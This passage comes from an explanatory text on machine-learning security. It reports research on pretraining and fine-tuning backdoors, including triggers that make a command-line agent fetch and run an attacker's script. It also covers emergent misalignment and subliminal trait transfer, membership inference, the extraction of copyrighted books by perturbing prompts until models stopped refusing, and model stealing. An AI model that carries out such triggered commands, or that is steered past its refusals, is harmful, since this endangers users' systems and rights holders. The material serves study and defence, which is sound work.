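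With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor appeared at about the same point in training at each size, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

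The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor when they resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate, here the share of texts with the trigger in which the model switched language, depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the share of poisoned examples varied from 0.1% to 5%. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs several separate steps to learn the link between the trigger and the switch.

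The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. In a test that trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed to pass 80% varied with the training step size, from 20 to 90 across the sizes they tried.

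Further clean training weakened the backdoors. The German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, and the speed depended on how the poison had been spread. A backdoor that Llama learned at the start of fine-tuning had almost vanished after 100,000 clean examples. Training directly against the bad behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, and 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the much longer post-training of a commercial model.

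### Backdoors that reach an agent's actions

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer's command line. In this post-training, which used only clean data, the models learned from example answers, preferences between answers, and practice tasks with a reward for correct commands.

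The backdoor made the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker could change the script at any time, so they could use the same backdoor first to steal files and later to delete them.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic". An honest user at a company with folders of that name could include such a path in a request, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the poisoning.

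They made 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 requests containing a trigger. The main attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. The table also gives the share of individual attempts that contained it.

| Model size | Ordinary path, 32 attempts | Ordinary path, single attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
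|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-attempt figure is relevant when an attacker needs to succeed only once among many users. For a single user of the largest agent, the chance of a successful attack would be about 50% with the path and less than 2% with the rare string. These figures are averages of three training runs, which differed widely. With the path, the attack's success rate over 32 attempts on the 1.7-billion-parameter agent ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

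Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, which taught the models to answer requests with commands, made the backdoor far more effective. With the path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's attack success rate over 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after this stage, and later stages barely changed it. The agents also responded to paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so they had learned a general pattern instead of a list of paths.

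Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose worked much better than those that imitated conversations with an agent. With the path, the rates at 4 billion parameters were 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learned something like a fact from the prose and that later training never contradicted it, whereas training on clean conversations could overwrite an imitated response. This may also explain why their backdoor survived when the German one did not, since the examples used against the German backdoor taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, while the agents' post-training never dealt with the planted link.

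Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks when trained on poisoned data and 58.3% when trained on clean data. On ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned agents never wrote the attacker's command after any stage of post-training. When the trigger was left out of the rare-string requests, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained on clean data never wrote it, even when the request contained a trigger.

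### How much poison a frontier model might need

One study gives its amounts in documents and the other mostly in percentages. The 250 gibberish documents contained about 420,000 tokens. In the main test of smaller amounts on the 4-billion-parameter agent, the lowest rate was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 tokens. The agent figures in the table come from single training runs with the rare string.

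| Backdoor | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | Succeeded in all three runs |
| Agent command, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% over 32 attempts |
| Agent command, 4 billion parameters | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% over 32 attempts |
| Agent command, 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% over 32 attempts |

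Similar amounts of text therefore produced a reliable gibberish backdoor and a barely detectable agent backdoor. At the lowest rate, the agent wrote the command in about one of every 1,400 single attempts. Hu and colleagues also trained five agents of various sizes with only 250 poisoned documents each, and none ever wrote the attacker's command. The comparison somewhat favors the gibberish attack, because its models did not go through post-training. But it shows that 250 documents are not enough to plant every kind of backdoor in every model.

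The difficulty of planting an agent backdoor in a frontier model, one of the strongest that companies have built, depends on whether the attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens, a share of 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, which is a hundred times what Hu and colleagues used and would be very hard to slip into a dataset. If their 100 million tokens were enough at any scale, the attacker would need only 0.001%. Their extra runs do not settle the question. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the rate was 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attack's results vary a great deal between runs.

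The rise in attack success with model size is more worrying, because all three sizes were trained on the same text and the same poison. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But a trend from three small models may not continue in larger ones, and frontier models go through far more post-training, sometimes after an extra stage of training on carefully chosen text. The experiments make it plausible that frontier agents could be poisoned, but they don't show that anyone could do it today.

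Hu and colleagues recommend checking where pretraining text comes from and giving less weight to anonymous web pages, but they did not measure how much either would help. A filter that looks for strange strings or scripted conversations would probably miss ordinary prose about ordinary file paths, and it would have to catch nearly all the poison if a small amount were enough for the attack to work. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control the agent's actions, for example by running it in isolation or asking a person to approve risky commands. Such controls work whatever the trigger is, because the attack has to end in a command.

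### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

In these attacks, the poisoned data contains the behaviour the attacker wants, but training can also produce behaviour that appears nowhere in the data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. When the training requests asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes, the model behaved normally in their standard tests, so the code alone did not explain the change.

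Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) and found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused it. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to filter out, had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

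To find the cause, they compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network of the kind Gorton and Lewis used to study superposition. One feature that became more active normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. The likely explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, and training it on bad advice makes an unpleasant one more active because such a character would give bad advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) support this account in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for text linked to such features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

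Wang and colleagues tested two defences that act on the data. When they mixed correct answers into the training set, misalignment appeared only once bad answers made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code, far more than the backdoor attacks need. The internal feature's activation rose when only 5% of the data was bad, before the model gave a malicious answer to any test question, so it could serve as an early warning. For the second defence, they trained the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of malicious answers to 0.1%.

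Some of this success may be an illusion, because the tests did not resemble the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave malicious answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format used in programming. The misbehaviour remained despite the clean data but had come to depend on a cue, which in effect made it an unintended backdoor.

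Later training on clean conversations worked better. After 10,000 examples, malicious answers fell to 0.41% with the programming format, still about ten times the rate without that format. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to each bad training example, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction. This greatly reduced misbehaviour in normal use, but the instruction then acted as a trigger, as did some harmless instructions with similar wording.

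### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Unlike bad advice, such data contains nothing obvious for a filter to detect. They told one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing every reply that contained anything except numbers, they fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the lists. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often.

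The effect may be fragile. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that traits passed on best at a certain add-on size, which varied by trait, and did not pass on at all when they trained every parameter. The context also had to match. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same introduction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

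However, an attacker can choose conditions that suit the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poisoning attack based on subliminal learning that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including having another model reword every example. The attack worked whichever models produced the data and trained on it. They recommend inspecting models after training as well as defending the data. Cloud and colleagues found that ordinary subliminal learning, by contrast, requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. Knowing which model produced the data would therefore help a developer avoid accidental transfer, but might not stop a deliberate attack.

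### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can in some cases strengthen the effect of poisoned data, though most developers would expect it to weaken the effect or leave it unchanged. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no such effect.

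Clean examples also made poisoning more effective in experiments without subliminal learning. Researchers trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, using 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that each had a white patch and the false label 7. The network then labelled only 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. In another test, the poisoned examples were cheating answers to simple tasks, each paired with an inoculation prompt. When the researchers replaced 80% of these examples with clean ones, the share of malicious answers under that prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

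Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Every poisoned list contains both the task, continuing numbers, and the name Michael, so the student could link German to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the model, and the link then stays hidden because ordinary conversations do not involve number lists. Clean lists show that the task does not go with German, which leaves the name. In their model, the share of the trait that appears when a conversation mentions the name is

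L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. With unrelated clean data, q = 0 and L stays at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the closeness of 0.76 to 72.0% does not test it. Stronger evidence is that German answers disappeared when the researchers removed the names or replaced all the clean lists with general instructions.

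This result is compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of documents needed is nearly constant. Their models were always trained on a vast amount of clean text without the trigger, which already provided enough contrast, so adding more made little difference. Clean data can still weaken the effect of poison when poisoned examples become so sparse that most training steps contain none. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models and LoRA, and did not test pretraining.

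The finding means that a developer who buys data from several suppliers could train a separate test model on each batch, find every batch harmless, and still create a backdoor by mixing them. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing anything that identifies a batch's source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing, because it could act as the trigger. They have not tested this measure, and it would not help if the trigger were a common name in the text itself.

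## Experiments that recover data or copy a model

An outsider can use a model's outputs to infer what was in its training data, as when a drop in the spam score revealed the project name "Heron". Similar methods can recover some of the model's parameters. In a large model, one training item usually has only a faint effect on the outputs, so the hard part is separating that effect from everything else that makes a text easy to predict.

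### Testing whether an item was in the training data

Membership inference usually starts from the model's loss on an item. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so a low loss suggests that the item was in the training data. But a nursery rhyme has a low loss in almost any language model, while a list of serial numbers has a high one. The strongest attacks therefore train reference models, some with the item and some without it, to estimate what loss to expect in each case.

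Suppose the reference models trained without an item give it an average loss of 3.0, and those trained on it give it an average loss of 2.9. In both groups, the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model under attack gives the item a loss of 2.85, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the first average and 0.5 below the second. That loss is therefore e^((1.5² − 0.5²)/2) ≈ 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the item as if it didn't.

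How much an attacker learns also depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a test flags 1% of the items that were in the training data and 0.1% of those that were not. A positive result then multiplies the odds that an item was in the data by ten. If an insurer thought there was a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the data, a positive result raises it to about 91%. If the insurer thought the chance was 1 in 1,000, the odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of only about 1%. Testing a million people with that 1 in 1,000 chance would flag about 10 correctly and 999 wrongly. The test can harm patients because being in the training data of a model for a particular disease can reveal a diagnosis.

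Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a strong attack on much larger models than earlier researchers had. They trained over 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and settled on 128 reference models per attack. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random training item gets a higher score than a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. For models that saw each item once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, and it did not rise steadily with the size of the model. But over ten passes through the same data, the AUC for one model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

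One attack scored items from a pool in which half were training items. Of the 1,000 items with the highest scores, 713 were training items, so even for these the odds rose on average only from 1:1 to about 2.5:1. Predictions for many individual items also flipped when the researchers changed the order of the training data. An attacker would need to train many models about as large as the target, which is hardly possible for a frontier model. The risk is greater for a small model trained with many passes over a small set of sensitive records.

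### Flawed tests of cheaper attacks

Attacks that need less computation use no reference models. They rely on, for example, the loss alone or the loss relative to how well the text compresses. Several studies reported an AUC of around 0.8 for such attacks on large language models. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found that flawed test sets produced these scores. In one of them, WikiMIA, the training items came from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the other items from pages dated after the start of 2023. A simple program that used only the words on each page, without querying a language model, identified 94.7% of the training items while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The best published attack had identified 43.2% at the same error rate.

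Programs of this kind beat the published attacks on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined. Even a one-month gap between the two groups produced detectable differences. Research papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a March deadline. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found strong differences of this sort in six test sets, and *FiMMIA* (2025) reports them in most test sets that combine text with other media.

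In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer test using models whose developers had published the training data, its order and copies of the model saved during training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, text used before a copy was saved differs from text used afterwards only in whether that copy had trained on it. Six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than guessing. This is compatible with the results of Hayes and colleagues, whose attack used far more computation and found a weak signal that the simpler attacks miss. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) attributes the attacks' weakness to huge datasets that models train on only once or a few times, and to the overlap between text inside and outside the data, since much writing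 repeats earlier writing.

Writers who suspect that a company trained a model on their work need to know how often a test wrongly indicates training. Measuring this requires comparable text that the model certainly did not train on, and text collected later differs in style and subject. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without a sample known to be outside the training data, nobody can properly evaluate any attack, including better future ones. A publisher can avoid this problem by picking one of 1,000 random strings, printing it in a book and keeping the other 999 secret. A model that was not trained on the book then has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the printed string the lowest loss.

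### Recovering text

Extraction is stronger evidence, because the attacker recovers the training text itself. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that some of it, including software licences, code and people's contact details, was copied from the training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually began to produce training text instead, in one case over 4,000 characters. The people whose details appear in such text may never have used the chatbot.

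A match between a model's output and its training data has to be long to count as evidence of memorisation, because a good language model can guess the end of many sentences it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, 50 tokens from a Wikipedia page and checked whether it continued the page exactly. It got the next 10 tokens right for 7.54% of pages in its training data, but also for about 1.84% of pages written after its training ended. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction. When the model had to get the next 50 tokens right, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%.

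### Average and worst-case memorisation

Averages like 0.74% can hide wide variation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) examined 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, and at each point they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. Such probabilities are normally tiny. Even a model with a 90% chance of getting each token right would reproduce all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

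Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. The table shows how much of two books each model would reproduce, in 50-token pieces, at two levels of probability. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Share reproduced with probability of at least 1% | Share reproduced with probability of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
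| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to write out the whole Harry Potter book almost word for word, though they had to insert a chapter heading whenever the model was about to stop. Most of the 200 books were much closer to *Sandman Slim* than to the Harry Potter book. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) puts estimates for language models in general at between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. Because books differ so much, these estimates are a poor guide to how much of a particular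 author's work a model can reproduce. Copyright cases usually concern particular works, so a rights holder needs the figure for the book in question.

A model can also store text that nobody could extract in practice. In a 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have trained on. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book, after removing quotations from older works. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker who made 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to recover only 12.3% word for word. The rest of the memorised text is of no use for piracy, but it could still matter in court, where lawyers dispute whether a model that stores a book is itself a copy of it.

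### Books from commercial models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and some also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested these safeguards on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers sent the instruction repeatedly with random changes, such as swapped capitals or "3" for "e", until one version worked. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order.

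| Model | Versions of the instruction tried | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and reported the run that recovered the most, so the table does not rank the models by safety. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and it may have stored much more. The researchers recovered 10% or less of most of the 13 books they tried, but they recovered nearly all of four from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them still in copyright. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and the attack failed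 at the first step. Companies have since replaced these models, and the results do not show how well the safeguards on newer ones work.

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can make it reproduce a book without supplying the book's opening words. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a writing assistant might. Before this training, GPT-4o's longest match with any of 81 test books was 26 words. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels made the models reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well in a test on one book, while training on machine-written stories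 had little effect. The likely explanation is that the books' text was already stored in the models and fine-tuning removed a tendency not to reproduce it.

The highest percentages need careful reading because Liu and colleagues counted every match of five words or more and combined the results of 100 attempts at each passage. When they tested authors who were not in the fine-tuning data, matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the matched words were in runs of more than 50 words. Short runs are weak evidence, as the Wikipedia test showed, though comparisons with unrelated books gave much lower scores. For some books, the evidence is strong by any measure. For example, runs of more than 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

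Unlike the earlier experimenters, who were all trying to extract training text, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models reproduce it without a deliberate attempt to extract it. They compared the outputs of three open models with the full training data, looking for matches of at least 50 tokens. Such matches appeared in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs when the prompt was an everyday sentence, and in 9.0% to 13.6% when it was the beginning of a training document. With no prompt, the share ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, but most of this text was licences, code and other boilerplate. None of the models had been trained as a chatbot, so the rates for commercial products may be higher or lower.

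### What raises memorisation and what reduces it

Repetition has a particularly strong effect on memorisation. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that language models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. This probably explains why models memorise famous books most, since other websites quote them at length. Larger models also tend to memorise more. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, whereas most of it could not be extracted from the 8-billion-parameter version. In the table above, however, the small Pythia model was slightly more likely than Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce parts of *Sandman Slim*.

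Longer prompts extract more of the text a model has memorized. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. A test with short prompts can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

Developers can remove repeated text before training. Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that this made models produce memorised text about a tenth as often, and that the models needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. But deduplication cannot protect text that appears only once. Barmina and colleagues found that 6.6% of one model's unprompted outputs contained a long passage that occurred once in the training data. Feldman's theorem gives a reason to expect some of this, since memorising rare examples can make a model more accurate.

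Differential privacy does protect text that appears only once, but it makes the model less capable. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. When Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from its training data, it found no case where the model produced the next 50. But by Google's comparison, the model was only about as capable as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. The guarantee also treated each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record, so a name repeated as often as "Heron" could still leak.

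### Copying the model

In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model itself, which harms its developer. A simple model can be copied exactly. Suppose the spam filter from the start is an online service that returns the probability of spam, p, for any message. The attacker can recover the score with s = ln(p/(1 − p)). An empty message gives p = 0.269, so the score is −1.0, which is the bias. "Free" gives p = 0.731 and a score of 1.0, so its weight is 2.0. Four more one-word messages reveal the other four weights. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used similar algebra and related methods to copy models that ran on Amazon's and BigML's online services, with a few thousand queries at most. If the service rounds the probabilities or returns only the label, the attacker needs more queries, but the attack can still work.

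An attacker can solve for the parameters of a large language model's last layer more easily than for the rest of the model. This layer takes the model's internal summary of the text, a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, and multiplies it by a fixed table of parameters to give a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens. Every list of 100,000 scores is therefore a combination of the same 2,000 patterns. An attacker who collects enough of these lists finds that after the first 2,000, each new one is a combination of earlier ones. This reveals the length of the internal summary and, apart from a choice of coordinates, the whole table.

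*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes this attack on commercial models. Their interfaces did not return every score, but they let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, which the researchers used to work out the missing scores. Copying the last layer of two small OpenAI models cost under $20. This was the first theft of exact information about a commercial language model of this type, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, a tiny part of the model, and left open whether such attacks would ever threaten developers more than imitation does.

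An attacker can also imitate a model without recovering its parameters, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. In 2023, a Stanford group made Alpaca by fine-tuning a small open model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for under $600. Later that year, Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained this way copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters, but barely improved on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

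More recent results suggest that imitation can transfer real ability when the answers include the reasoning. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 US mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters. DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning. A rival would have to collect answers through a public interface, as large copying campaigns against commercial models do. Many companies now hide or summarise the reasoning in those answers.

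A copy can also harm the original's users, because attackers can use it to build adversarial examples that transfer to the original.

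## Experiments with inputs unlike the training data

The six-parameter spam filter let Spanish spam through because it had learned only from English mail. Researchers call it distribution shift when the inputs a model receives in use come from a different distribution from its training examples. This often happens by accident, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. An attacker can also cause it by searching for unfamiliar inputs that the model gets wrong, instead of making tiny changes to familiar ones.

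An average error rate is a fair guide to the harm when inputs differ from the training data by accident, but a poor guide when an attacker chooses them. If a model misreads 1% of the X-rays from a new hospital, about one patient in a hundred gets a wrong result. An attacker who finds a kind of input that reliably causes an error can send it every time, however low the average error rate is.

Even a slight, unintended difference between training and test data can lower a classifier's accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, apparently because the new images were slightly harder. Ordinary tests rarely measure the effect of larger differences.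 According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, most benchmarks still use the kinds of everyday photographs and short English captions that the models trained on, although people also use the models on medical images, charts and screenshots.

### Shortcut learning in chest X-rays

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data like the training data but fails on other data. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but once the shapes could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to tell them apart by position. People would expect it to use shape,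 but the training images favoured neither rule.

A medical case shows how a shortcut can go unnoticed. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. A model trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

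The model got its high score partly by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A program that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital would have had an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the model on one hospital at a time, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

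A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

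To test whether the model was using this clue, they built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
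| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

An uneven split made the model look better on the usual test and perform worse elsewhere. But the Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection included only 39 cases of pneumonia. In the original data, models did clearly worse at outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* later reported a similar problem with COVID-19 models, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Training on X-rays from a single region did not prevent the loss, although the researchers had expected those images to contain fewer misleading clues.

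Shortcuts help attackers because changing the clue a model relies on may be enough to change its answer. If a model relied on a marker at the edge of an X-ray, someone who wanted a false diagnosis for an insurance claim could alter the marker without changing the image of the lungs. Zech and colleagues did not test such an attack.

### Models that tie on the usual test

If a shortcut improves the test score, as the hospital clue did, most models trained on the same data will probably learn it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere, so which one the developer gets depends on chance.

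They trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

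| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
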